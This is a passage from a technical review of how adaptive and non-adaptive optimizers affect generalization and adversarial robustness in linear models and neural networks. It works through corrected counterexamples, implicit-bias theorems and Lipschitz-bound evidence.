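Starting from zero, SGD can reach only weighted sums of the training examples, so it ends at the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₂. In this sum, each positive example has a coefficient α₊ and each negative example a coefficient α₋. Fitting the labels requires

(3n₊ + 1)α₊ + n₋α₋ = 1

n₊α₊ + (3n₋ + 5)α₋ = −1

The solution is

α₊ = (4n₋ + 5)/D and α₋ = −(4n₊ + 1)/D, with D = 8n₊n₋ + 15n₊ + 3n₋ + 5

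These coefficients include Khoury's corrections. Wilson and colleagues wrote 3 instead of 5 in the second equation and omitted the minus sign of α₋. They concluded that SGD makes no errors if n₊ is greater than n₋/3. With the corrected coefficients, SGD makes no errors as long as the training set has at least one example of each class.

The label feature's weight is a = n₊α₊ − n₋α₋, and all n examples contribute to it with the same sign. Each constant feature has weight c = n₊α₊ + n₋α₋, where the contributions of the two classes nearly cancel. Each private feature's weight is a single coefficient, α₊ or α₋. As the training set grows, a tends to 1 and all other weights tend to 0.

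### How small a perturbation flips the answer

For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ2 change that flips an answer is the size of the output divided by ‖w‖₂. For ℓ∞ changes the divisor is ‖w‖₁. The adaptive solution has 3 + n₊ + 5n₋ weights of equal size, and its output on a new positive example is three times that size. It therefore tolerates perturbations up to

- 3/√(3 + n₊ + 5n₋) in ℓ2
- 3/(3 + n₊ + 5n₋) in ℓ∞

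These limits shrink as 1/√n and 1/n. Khoury's Theorem 1 gives the same ℓ∞ limit, but its printed ℓ2 limit is √(9n₊ + 1125n₋ + 27)/(n₊ + 25n₋ + 3). The ℓ2 limits differ because the proof assigns a weight of 5 to the private features of negative examples, although the solution has five features of weight 1 for each such example. The printed limit is slightly too large but shrinks at the same rate.

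For SGD, Khoury gives long formulas in Theorem 3. They simplify because ‖w‖₂² equals a, and ‖w‖₁ equals 4a if n₊ is greater than n₋/5. SGD's solution then tolerates

- (a ± 2c)/√a in ℓ2
- (a ± 2c)/(4a) in ℓ∞

with the plus sign for positive examples and the minus sign for negative ones. Since a tends to 1 and c to zero, the limits are 1 and 1/4. (Two coefficients in the printed ℓ2 formula are also wrong, but the effect is negligible.)

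With 100 training examples of each class, the two solutions are:

| | Adaptive | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the label feature | 0.25 | 0.985 |
| Weight on each constant feature | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Size of each private weight | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Output, new positive example | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Output, new negative example | 0.25 (wrong) | −0.975 |
| Tolerated ℓ2 change, positive / negative | 0.122 / none | 1.002 / 0.983 |
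| Tolerated ℓ∞ change, positive / negative | 0.005 / none | 0.252 / 0.248 |

Theorem 1 as printed would give 0.129 instead of 0.122. The formula for the adaptive solution does not apply when the classes are exactly equal in size, because the constant features then have no gradient at the first step. It does apply with 101 positive and 99 negative examples, and the figures are almost the same.

The adaptive solution gives the same answer to every new example, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every feature would flip about 11% of its answers on positive examples. The same noise would practically never flip an answer of the SGD solution, whose outputs are about ten standard deviations from zero.

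The effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 151 for the adaptive solution and 3.9 for the SGD solution. The ℓ∞ result is less intuitive because the adaptive solution avoids large individual weights, and Khoury notes that one might therefore expect it to resist these attacks.

A model with a weight of 1 on the label feature and zero elsewhere would be more robust than SGD's solution, tolerating a change of 1 in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. SGD's solution tolerates nearly as large an ℓ2 change, but its 600 small private weights add up to about 3, which reduces its ℓ∞ tolerance to a quarter. SGD cannot reach the more robust model when it starts from zero, because that model's weight vector is not a weighted sum of the training examples.

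### Keeping the fragility without the clean errors

The optimizers that Ma and colleagues compare differ in robustness but hardly in clean performance. The 2017 counterexample seems to describe a different problem, because its adaptive solution fails on half of the unmodified examples.

However, the clean errors depend on the constant features. Suppose these are absent and every example, positive or negative, has one private feature. The argument for equal weights still holds, and the adaptive solution now has weights of size 1/2. Its output on a new example is y/2, which always has the correct sign. With 200 training examples, the two solutions compare as follows:

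| | Adaptive | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new examples | 100% | 100% |
| Tolerated ℓ2 change | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Tolerated ℓ∞ change | 0.005 | 0.5 |

This version is much closer to what Ma and colleagues found. The adaptive method is as accurate as SGD on clean data but tolerates an ℓ2 change only one fourteenth as large.

The cause still differs from the one in their linear model, where the unused direction has neither variance nor a gradient. Private features vary in the training data, and each has a small gradient that the adaptive method scales up. The effect therefore occurs even though every private feature is a coordinate axis, whereas the three-pixel effect disappears in such coordinates.

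The two mechanisms also respond differently to more data. In the model of Ma and colleagues, signGD puts weight on the unused direction even with unlimited data. The counterexample's private features matter only because each matches the label of a single training example by chance. If the number of features stayed fixed while the number of examples grew, these chance matches would fade. The rates of 1/√n and 1/n assume that every example adds new features. Images of a given size have a fixed number of pixels, so the rates do not apply to image classifiers.

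### The experiments of 2017

Wilson and colleagues also trained deep networks on four tasks, running each configuration five times. They compared SGD, with and without momentum, to Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad, although RMSprop was unavailable for one task. They tuned the initial learning rate and its decay and left all other settings at their defaults.

The largest gap was in image classification. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSprop, the best adaptive method. The gap was smaller on the language tasks. For a network predicting the text of *War and Peace* one character at a time, SGD had the lowest test loss, but RMSprop came close. In one of two sentence-parsing experiments, SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. In the other, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst results on held-out data.

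This last result matches the theory best, because a good fit to the training data came with poor performance on new data. The CIFAR-10 result matches it less well. The adaptive methods had lower training error at first, but by epoch 100 SGD did better on both training and test data. Part of SGD's final advantage may therefore have come from better optimization.

### Tuning and step sizes

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, attribute the gap to incomplete tuning. They point out that Adam can approximate SGD with momentum when δ is much larger than √v, because the denominator is then almost the same for every weight and the rescaling disappears. Adam with all its settings tuned should therefore never do worse than SGD with momentum.

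A follow-up experiment used the 2017 code on the CIFAR-10 task. When only the initial learning rate was tuned, RMSprop and Adam again had higher test error than the other optimizers. When momentum and δ were also tuned, all optimizers reached nearly the same error. In a second set-up with a different range of learning-rate schedules, tuning the schedule was enough to close the gap.

The second result is the stronger reply to Wilson and colleagues because tuning the schedule leaves the rescaling in place. Tuning δ may close the gap by turning Adam into SGD, which would not show that rescaling is harmless. Choi and colleagues sometimes needed values of δ many orders of magnitude above the default, including 9,475 for a variant of Adam on ImageNet.

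The criticism is also relevant to the robustness comparison. Ma and colleagues used PyTorch's default settings for everything except the learning rate, so their result is for Adam with a tiny δ. In the 2017 construction, a sufficiently large δ would make Adam as accurate and robust as SGD, but whether an intermediate value would do the same for image classifiers is unknown.

Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, separated the length of an optimizer's steps from their direction. At every step, they computed the updates of two optimizers and combined the length of one with the direction of the other, separately for each layer. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent:

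| Step length from | SGD's direction | Adam's direction | Adagrad's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.4 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Adam | 74.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Adagrad | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.3 |

Adagrad's deficit of about ten points comes from its step lengths, since its direction works well with SGD's step lengths. Direction also matters, because SGD's own direction scores 1.7 to 2.6 points higher with those same step lengths, while repeated runs differed by no more than 0.1 points. The combinations were not tuned separately, so better settings might remove some of this lead.

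Agarwal and colleagues also tried to repeat the 2017 experiments. They reproduced the CIFAR-10 result almost exactly but found the opposite ranking on *War and Peace*. The two parsing experiments ran into problems with old software and were inconclusive.

### Weight decay

*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (Shah, Basu and colleagues, 2020) shows that an ℓ2 penalty on the weights gives the linear regression loss a single minimum, and that both adaptive and non-adaptive methods converge to it with a suitable learning rate. In the 2017 problem, a small penalty would eventually bring Adam close to SGD's solution.

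AdamW instead uses decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed this in 2017 to correct how Adam handles weight decay, but it would not help in the 2017 construction. Shrinking equal weights by the same proportion leaves them equal, and the next gradient is still a multiple of the first. AdamW would therefore label every new example positive, as Adam does. If decoupled decay improves the accuracy of real networks, it must do so through an effect that is absent from this construction.

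### When rare features are informative

Many rare features are useful, unlike the private features in the 2017 construction. An uncommon word may appear in one sentence out of thousands and still determine what that sentence means. SGD learns the word's weight slowly because its gradient is usually zero. An adaptive method compensates with larger steps, which cause overfitting in the 2017 construction but help when the rare feature also matters for new data.

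Agarwal and colleagues constructed an opposing example in which correct classification depends on every feature and some features are rare. Adagrad learns the rare features quickly, while SGD's test error falls very slowly. They warn against drawing general conclusions from either example.

Shah and colleagues shrank the label feature in the 2017 construction from ±1 to between ±1/8 and ±1/32. This reversed the ranking in five of six settings, with Adam more accurate than GD on new examples. With ten training examples and a label feature of ±1/32, for instance, Adam reached 91% and GD 63%. An Adagrad variant with much stronger rescaling reached at least 99% in all six settings.

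Equal weighting does not explain Adam's result. If positive examples are in the majority, Adam should label everything positive, because the argument of Wilson and colleagues still applies to the smaller label feature. But Adam's weights typically ended within 0.18 of GD's, so small differences in outputs near zero must have determined the accuracy. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the data, but the reason remains unclear.

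Higher accuracy does not make a model robust in this counterexample, because any model that classifies the new examples correctly is fragile, regardless of the optimizer. The shrunken label feature is an informative low-variance direction. When its value is ±1/32, the two classes differ by only 1/16 along it, so no linear model can tolerate ℓ2 changes of more than 1/32 on average across the two classes.

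### The debate in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) still repeats the claim that adaptive methods generalize worse than SGD, including the finding that their test error levels off above SGD's even after careful tuning. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) also cites the linear result, but describes the effect of small batches on Adam's generalization as largely unexplored.

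Much of the recent work is instead about why SGD trains some models so poorly. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which SGD reduced the loss on rare words much more slowly than Adam. The gap between the optimizers disappeared when the classes were balanced.

But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* reports a gap of about 11% in training loss in Adam's favor on human DNA, which has a vocabulary of five symbols, with the four main ones about equally common. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, using a modernized vision transformer and gradient clipping reduced Adam's lead by about 93%.

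The same study finds that the ranking depends on architecture and batch size. On ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, SGD reached a 13% lower training loss than Adam with a ResNet-50. Three changes to the network (a different normalization, a different activation function and convolutions that treat each channel separately) turned this into a 12% disadvantage for SGD. With the number of training examples fixed, larger batches generally shifted the advantage from SGD to Adam. But Adam led at every batch size on the DNA data, and SGD still led with the ResNet-50 at a batch size of 65,536.

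These results concern training loss, but many of the runs used each example only once, so their training loss approximates the loss on unseen data. The 2017 problem can hardly arise in such runs, because it requires a model to fit the same examples repeatedly until their private features account for part of the fit. It can still arise in image classifiers trained for 100 or 200 epochs, like those in the robustness comparisons.

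## Does a larger weight norm account for the difference?

A larger weight norm accounts for the difference in linear models, as long as the norm matches the type of perturbation. For deep networks, the evidence is a loose upper bound on sensitivity. This bound is lowest for SGD on all seven datasets that Ma and colleagues used, but it does not predict how much robustness differs.

### Each type of perturbation has its own norm

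A linear classifier answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, so its decision boundary lies where w·x = 0. An input change Δ shifts the output by w·Δ. If the ℓp length of Δ may not exceed ε, the largest possible shift is

ε‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other, so ‖w‖₂ determines the effect of an ℓ2 attack and ‖w‖₁ that of an ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change across all pixels. The most damaging attack puts all of that change on the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so only that value, ‖w‖∞, matters.

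For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the size of the output divided by the dual norm of the weights. Doubling all the weights doubles both and leaves the distance unchanged, so the weight norm is informative about this distance only relative to the size of the outputs.

Take a training set of two points, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Three classifiers that get both points right lie at these distances from them:

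| Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each classifier achieves the best possible value in one column. Starting from zero, GD moves along (2, 1). SignGD moves along (1, 1), because both gradient components have the same sign, and ends up with the largest ℓ1 distance and the smallest ℓ∞ distance. As in the three-pixel model, signGD puts weight on a direction in which the data do not vary, here (1, −2)/√5, and GD does not.

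The differences grow when there are many low-variance inputs. Suppose the first input is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 100 other inputs are 0.01 and −0.01 respectively. SignGD gives all 101 inputs the same weight, while GD gives each of the 100 smaller inputs a hundredth of the first input's weight. SignGD's classifier then tolerates an ℓ1 change of up to 2 before its prediction changes, compared with 1.01 for GD's. The limits for SignGD and GD are 0.20 and 1.00 in ℓ2, and 0.02 and 0.50 in ℓ∞.

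### What GD and signGD favor

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or a similar loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. If a linear model can separate the classes, the weights keep growing, but their direction, which determines the decision boundary, usually converges. Theorems on implicit bias describe the limiting direction in terms of the margin, which is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training set, divided by a norm of w.

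Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved a general rule for steepest descent. Among all steps of a given size, steepest descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest, and the choice of norm determines what counts as size:

- With the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient, as in GD.
- With the ℓ∞ norm, every weight moves by the same amount in the direction given by its gradient's sign.
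- With the ℓ1 norm, only the weight with the largest gradient moves, a method called coordinate descent.

For separable data, the exponential loss and small enough steps, the margin in the chosen norm approaches its maximum from any starting weights. GD therefore favors solutions with a small ‖w‖₂ relative to their outputs, and sign-based steps favor a small ‖w‖∞. In the two-point example, the three methods reach (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Unlike signGD's steps, those in the theorem scale with the sum of the absolute gradients, but *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* cites proofs that signGD reaches the same solution.

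Researchers call the margin divided by ‖w‖∞ the "ℓ∞ margin", but by duality it measures ℓ1 distance. An optimizer that maximizes it therefore protects the training points against ℓ1 perturbations. Protection against ℓ∞ perturbations requires a small ‖w‖₁, which coordinate descent favors. Coordinate descent is nearly the opposite of an adaptive method, since it changes one weight per step while signGD changes all of them by the same amount.

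The adaptive solution of the 2017 counterexample is fragile under ℓ∞ attacks, but under ℓ1 attacks it is more robust than SGD's solution on new positive examples, tolerating a change of 3 compared with 1.01. It still mislabels every negative example. In the version of the problem without constant features, the adaptive solution is more robust to ℓ1 attacks only on the training set. The training points lie at an ℓ1 distance of 2 from its boundary and about 1 from SGD's, but new examples lie at a distance of 1 from both.

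### Squared loss follows no such rule

Ma and colleagues compared GD and signGD on a regression model with squared loss, and the rule for steepest descent does not extend to that loss. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two data points in which steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm does not reach the solution with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm, even with infinitesimal steps.

The three-pixel model shows the same tendency, but signGD stops short of the optimum. Its largest pixel weight is 8.2, compared with 10.0 for GD. The lowest value possible without raising the clean loss is 7.6, which would need a bend weight of about −5.8 instead of −4.3. For perturbations of size 1, the two solutions respond as follows:

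| Limit on the perturbation | Largest change in output, GD | Largest change in output, signGD |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| ℓ2 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 17.0 | 20.5 |

So SignGD is 7% more sensitive than GD to ℓ2 changes and 21% more sensitive to ℓ∞ changes, but 18% less sensitive to ℓ1 changes. The conclusion that GD is more robust in this model depends on measuring perturbations in ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

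### Why theorems about Adam disagree

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that in linear classification Adam, like signGD, brings the margin divided by ‖w‖∞ towards its maximum as training continues. The proof assumes gradients from the full dataset, a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, β₁ no larger than β₂, no constant δ in Adam's denominator, and no zero entries in the initial gradient.

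Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They studied networks in which multiplying all weights by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, as in ReLU networks without bias terms. For RMSprop and for Adam without momentum, they proved that the weights approach the direction of a KKT point of the ℓ2 margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be an optimum. GD has the same guarantee on these networks, so by this result Adam and RMSprop have no implicit bias distinct from GD's.

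The conflict comes from the constant δ. Once the network fits the training data, all gradients shrink towards zero. A positive δ eventually becomes much larger than √v, and Adam then behaves like GD. Wang and colleagues assume a positive δ and describe this final phase. Zhang and colleagues set δ to zero, so the phase never occurs. They argue that this is closer to practice, because training rarely lasts until √v is as small as δ.

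They also ran a simulation with 50 random points in 50 dimensions, using whichever of ten datasets had the largest difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ maximum-margin solutions. After a million steps, Adam's margin was close to the ℓ∞ optimum both without δ and with δ = 10⁻⁸, while GD approached the ℓ2 optimum.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, derived how long each phase lasts when δ is small but positive. Adam's steps resemble signGD's at first and GD's later, but the classifier changes much later than the steps do. When the steps change, the weights have already grown to order log(1/δ), and turning a vector that long requires a comparable amount of further movement. GD-like steps are tiny when the fit is nearly perfect, and the distance they cover grows only logarithmically with the sum of the learning rates.

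If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the steps become nearly proportional to the gradient after on the order of log(1/δ)² iterations, where log(1/δ)² is about 340 for δ = 10⁻⁸. Getting substantially closer to the best ℓ2 margin takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/δ, with an unknown exponent. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, getting closer to that margin takes a number of iterations exponential in a power of 1/δ. In simulations on eight synthetic datasets with δ = 10⁻¹¹, the steps were already nearly proportional to the gradient when about 83% of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained. Zhang and colleagues' theorem therefore better describes full-batch training of a linear model at any realistic stopping time.

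Adagrad fits neither description. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that Adagrad's sums of squared gradients stay finite under the exponential loss. The denominators in its updates therefore settle at values that depend on the early steps, and the final direction of the weights depends on their starting values and the learning rate. Wang and colleagues found the same sensitivity to initialization in neural networks.

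### Small batches and deep networks

With a batch size of one, Adam can lose its bias toward a small ‖w‖∞. This happens on the structured datasets in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, where all coordinates of a point have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2) and (3, 3, −3, −3). In a linear classifier, the gradient from one example is a multiple of that example, so its square is the same in every coordinate. The running average of these squares, v, is then the same for every weight, so Adam scales all coordinates equally and approaches GD's solution. With full batches, the gradient combines several examples and its entries differ in size, so Adam again scales the coordinates differently.

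On other data, the outcome depends on the dataset. When β₂ is close to 1, one pass of single-example Adam moves the weights approximately along

∇L / √(Σᵢ (∇Lᵢ)²)

where ∇L is the gradient of the full loss, ∇Lᵢ the gradient from example i, and all operations apply to each weight separately. The denominator stays large for a weight whose gradients cancel across examples, whereas full-batch Adam would scale such a weight up. On ten Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam settled in a direction that matched neither maximum-margin solution but was closer to GD's than full-batch Adam's was. The theorems assume that no input entry is exactly zero. This rules out images with black pixels stored as zero, and also the 2017 counterexample.

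For Adam without δ, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result of Zhang and colleagues to deep networks. It shows that Adam approaches a KKT point of the ℓ∞ margin problem if the direction of the weights converges and the learning rate decays fast enough. The result requires a smooth network, which rules out the ordinary ReLU but allows its square.

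The results compare as follows:

| Result | Model | Gradients from | δ | Norm kept small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | linear | full dataset | zero | ‖w‖∞ |
| Fan and Szepesvári | linear | full dataset | small, positive | ‖w‖∞ for a long time, eventually ‖w‖₂ |
| *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam* | linear | one example | zero | depends on the data |
| Wang and colleagues | homogeneous network | full dataset | positive | ‖w‖₂ |
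| Gronich and Vardi | smooth homogeneous network | full dataset | zero | ‖w‖∞ |

In the last two rows, w contains the weights of all layers, so duality no longer connects its norm to distances between inputs. A linear model has one weight per pixel, so limiting the weights limits the response to each pixel. In a network, the response to a pixel depends on products of weights along many paths, so it can be large even when the largest weight is small.

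The linear analysis predicts Khoury's experimental results poorly. With one weight per pixel, a preference for small ‖w‖∞ should hurt most under ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST, however, RMSprop did worse than SGD against ℓ2 attacks and clearly better against ℓ∞ attacks. Neither Khoury nor Ma and colleagues used ℓ1 attacks, so the prediction that adaptive methods have an advantage under them remains open.

Even for linear models, the norm that matches the perturbation is not always the best one to keep small. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues derived error bounds for linear classifiers trained to withstand perturbations in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024). Under ℓ∞ perturbations, a small ‖w‖₁ gives the better bound if only a few inputs matter for the label and most inputs are non-zero, while a small ‖w‖₂ gives the better bound if all inputs matter and most are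 zero. Robustness on new data depends on how well the classifier generalizes as well as on how far its decision boundary is from the training points.

### The Lipschitz constant and its upper bound

Networks have no single weight vector, so Ma and colleagues replaced the norm by a measure of sensitivity. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖

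for every pair of inputs. For a linear model with one output, L is the dual norm of w. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, L is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, never increases a distance. In a chain of layers φ₁, …, φₗ, the stretching factors multiply at worst, so

L(f) ≤ L(φ₁) · L(φ₂) · … · L(φₗ)

Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, so Ma and colleagues report this product. They compare it with robust accuracy averaged over noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks, using top-5 accuracy for CIFAR-100 and Caltech101:

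| Dataset | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam | Bound, RMSprop | Robust accuracy, SGD | Robust accuracy, Adam | Robust accuracy, RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.21 | 77.97 | 65.64 | 63.54 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.83 | 8.12 | 5.11 | 77.95 | 67.60 | 71.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.81 | 28.70 | 37.75 | 63.21 | 57.71 | 56.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.41 | 41.87 | 41.71 | 55.65 | 45.25 | 47.55 |
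| SVHN | 22.65 | 30.45 | 28.31 | 69.08 | 65.60 | 65.37 |
| Caltech101 | 18.53 | 26.20 | 45.84 | 71.42 | 55.03 | 53.16 |
| Imagenette | 23.99 | 28.55 | 27.11 | 67.59 | 58.86 | 57.98 |

SGD has the lowest bound and the highest robust accuracy on all seven datasets. If the bound had nothing to do with the optimizer, the probability of SGD having the lowest bound on all seven would be about 1 in 2,200. The association between SGD and a lower bound is therefore real, but it does not show that the lower bound makes the networks robust, because SGD could affect the bound and robustness separately.

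### How well the bound predicts robustness

Comparing Adam with RMSprop gives a test that does not depend on SGD. The optimizer whose bound is lower is more robust on five of the seven datasets, all except SVHN and Imagenette. Guessing would do at least this well 23% of the time, so the five successes are not strong evidence for the bound. The two failures are also weak evidence against it, because the accuracy differences are less than a point.

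The sizes of the differences agree less well. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is only 3.6% higher than SGD's, but its robust accuracy is 10.4 points lower. If sensitivity differed by 3.6% and the networks were otherwise alike, SGD's network would withstand perturbations 3.6% larger at the same accuracy. That would produce a 10.4-point gap only if accuracy fell steeply enough to go from 100% to zero while the perturbation grew by about 40%. Something other than the measured bound must account for most of the gap.

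CIFAR-10 has the opposite mismatch. Adam's bound is 7% higher than SGD's, and its robust accuracy is 5.5 points lower. RMSprop's bound is 32% higher than Adam's, but its robust accuracy is only 1.2 points lower.

Averaging also hides a difference between the results for noise and for attacks. On Caltech101, RMSprop has by far the highest bound, which fits its collapse under the medium ℓ2 attack. Under medium noise, however, it is much more robust than Adam, although its higher bound would predict the opposite. A Lipschitz constant limits the worst possible change, and random noise rarely causes a change close to that limit.

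The bounds are surprisingly low for products. A bound of 26.81 for an 18-layer network means an average factor of only about 1.2 per layer, in networks trained without weight decay. Logarithms of the products could easily be this size, although the table labels the entries as the products themselves. If the entries were natural logarithms, the CIFAR-100 bounds would differ by a factor of 4.3, which could plausibly explain the accuracy gap. But RMSprop's bound on CIFAR-10 would then be about 8,500 times Adam's, for an accuracy difference of 1.2 points. The rankings are the same on either reading, but the sizes of the differences in the bounds don't match those in accuracy.

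### Why a loose bound is weak evidence

The product can be much larger than the true constant. For example, the function max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network can compute it using two layers, each with weights 1 and −1, with a ReLU between them. Each layer can stretch a vector by a factor of √2, so the product is 2. Composing ten of these blocks still gives the function x, but the product is then 1,024.

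The product is this large because it describes the worst case, in which the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs let all of it through. How close a network comes to this case depends on how its layers align, which may differ between optimizers. One network can therefore have a larger bound than another but a smaller true constant. A high bound doesn't show that a network is sensitive, although a low bound does guarantee limited sensitivity.

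Even the exact constant would be an imperfect measure, because it covers all possible inputs, and a network may be very steep in regions that no test image or attack reaches.

The bound also leaves out the scale of the outputs. If the highest score exceeds the next by m, no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below m/(√2 L) can alter the predicted class, where L is the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. Robustness depends on the ratio of m to L, and scaling up all the scores raises L without changing this ratio. Ma and colleagues report the bounds without the differences between the top two scores. Scaling up the scores keeps lowering the loss after an image is classified correctly, so a network that fits its training data more closely will tend to have a higher bound for this reason alone. If Adam and RMSprop reached a lower training loss than SGD in the same 200 epochs, their bounds could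 be higher even with no difference in robustness.

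## Can learning low-variance directions make a model more robust?

Learning a low-variance direction can make a model more robust if the direction carries information that the rest of the input lacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary training leaves classifiers fragile because gradient descent learns such directions too slowly. Ma and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, attributing fragility to the weight a classifier puts on directions it does not need. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different directions.

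### Classes that overlap where the data vary most

Earlier research traced adversarial examples to redundant input dimensions such as background pixels. Haldar and colleagues point out that dimension reduction does not make networks robust in practice, as it should if these dimensions were the only cause. They look for a further cause in directions that vary little but are useful.

Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The beak distinguishes the hummingbird from those insects. A classifier that relies on wing length and has only begun to use the beak can label every animal correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to some of them.

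In the formal version, each input has a high-variance part and a low-variance part, which the paper calls on-manifold and off-manifold. The high-variance part has d features. In the positive class, each is uniform between −k and l − k, and in the negative class between −(l − k) and k. The classes therefore overlap between −k and k, and the share of each class in the overlap is

ν = (2k/l)^d

(The paper prints k/l, but the overlapping interval has length 2k.) With l = 10 and k = 1, the overlap is 20% for one feature and 0.8% for three. The low-variance features are also uniformly distributed within each class, with a smaller standard deviation σ⊥, and they separate the classes completely.

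Haldar and colleagues analyze GD on the logistic loss, for a linear model and for a linear network with two layers. To bring the weights within a distance δ of their best values, GD needs a number of steps of the order of

- log(1/δ) for the high-variance features
- (σ∥/σ⊥)² log(1/δ) for the low-variance features

where σ∥ is the standard deviation of the high-variance features within a class. If σ⊥ is a tenth of σ∥, the second number is 100 times the first. The loss can still fall quickly at first. The high-variance features alone can bring it down to about ν log 2, since the best guess in the overlap is 50:50 and costs log 2. With an overlap of 0.8%, that floor is only 0.006, so training can look finished before the model has learned the low-variance features. Haldar and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence.

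The theorems state the step counts as lower bounds, but the proofs show that this many steps are enough, not that GD needs them. The theorems also consider only the variance within each class, while GD's speed depends on the distance between the classes as well. For example, a beak coded as +1 for birds and −1 for insects has no variance within either class, so the theorem would make the learning time infinite, but GD would learn it quickly. GD learns a direction slowly only if the two classes lie close together along it, which also limits how much robustness the direction can provide.

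### A two-feature example

Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two features. The first feature equals the label for 90% of the examples and is zero for the other 10%, which are ambiguous. The second feature is always 0.1 times the label. A linear model starts with zero weights and minimizes half the mean squared error. The table shows the ℓ2 distance from each kind of example to the decision boundary.

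| Optimizer and steps | Weights | Ordinary examples | Ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, 3 steps (η = 1) | (0.99, 0.13) | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| GD, 100 steps | (0.90, 1.03) | 0.73 | 0.075 |
| GD, 1,000 steps | (0.37, 6.32) | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| signGD, 91 steps (η = 0.01) | (0.91, 0.91) | 0.78 | 0.071 |
| Both, at the end | (0, 10) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Every model in the table classifies all unmodified examples correctly. The first and fourth models have nearly the same weights as the GD and signGD solutions, respectively, in the earlier example where a high frequency merely duplicated a low one. GD's weights are more robust when there are no ambiguous examples, tolerating a change of 1.00 compared with 0.78 for signGD's, but when there are ambiguous examples, signGD's weights tolerate a change to them more than five times as large as GD's do.

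Which model is more robust overall depends on the size of the attack. At ε = 0.05, the early GD model has 90% accuracy and the signGD model has 100%. At ε = 0.9, the GD model's accuracy is still 90%, but the signGD model's accuracy falls to 0%. Longer training has a similar drawback. After 1,000 steps, GD has moved the boundary as far as possible from the ambiguous examples, but an attack with ε = 0.2 now succeeds on every input.

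The limit of 0.1 applies to every classifier, because the ambiguous examples of the two classes are only 0.2 apart and any boundary between them lies within 0.1 of at least one class. Relying on a low-variance direction can therefore make a model robust to perturbations of up to half the gap between the classes, but it leaves the model vulnerable to larger ones.

### Long training and second-order steps

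Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix, which lengthens steps in flat directions and shortens them in steep ones. In the theory of Haldar and colleagues, this removes the factor (σ∥/σ⊥)² from the learning time. The exact inverse takes too much computation for a large network, so they used K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one of which is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs.

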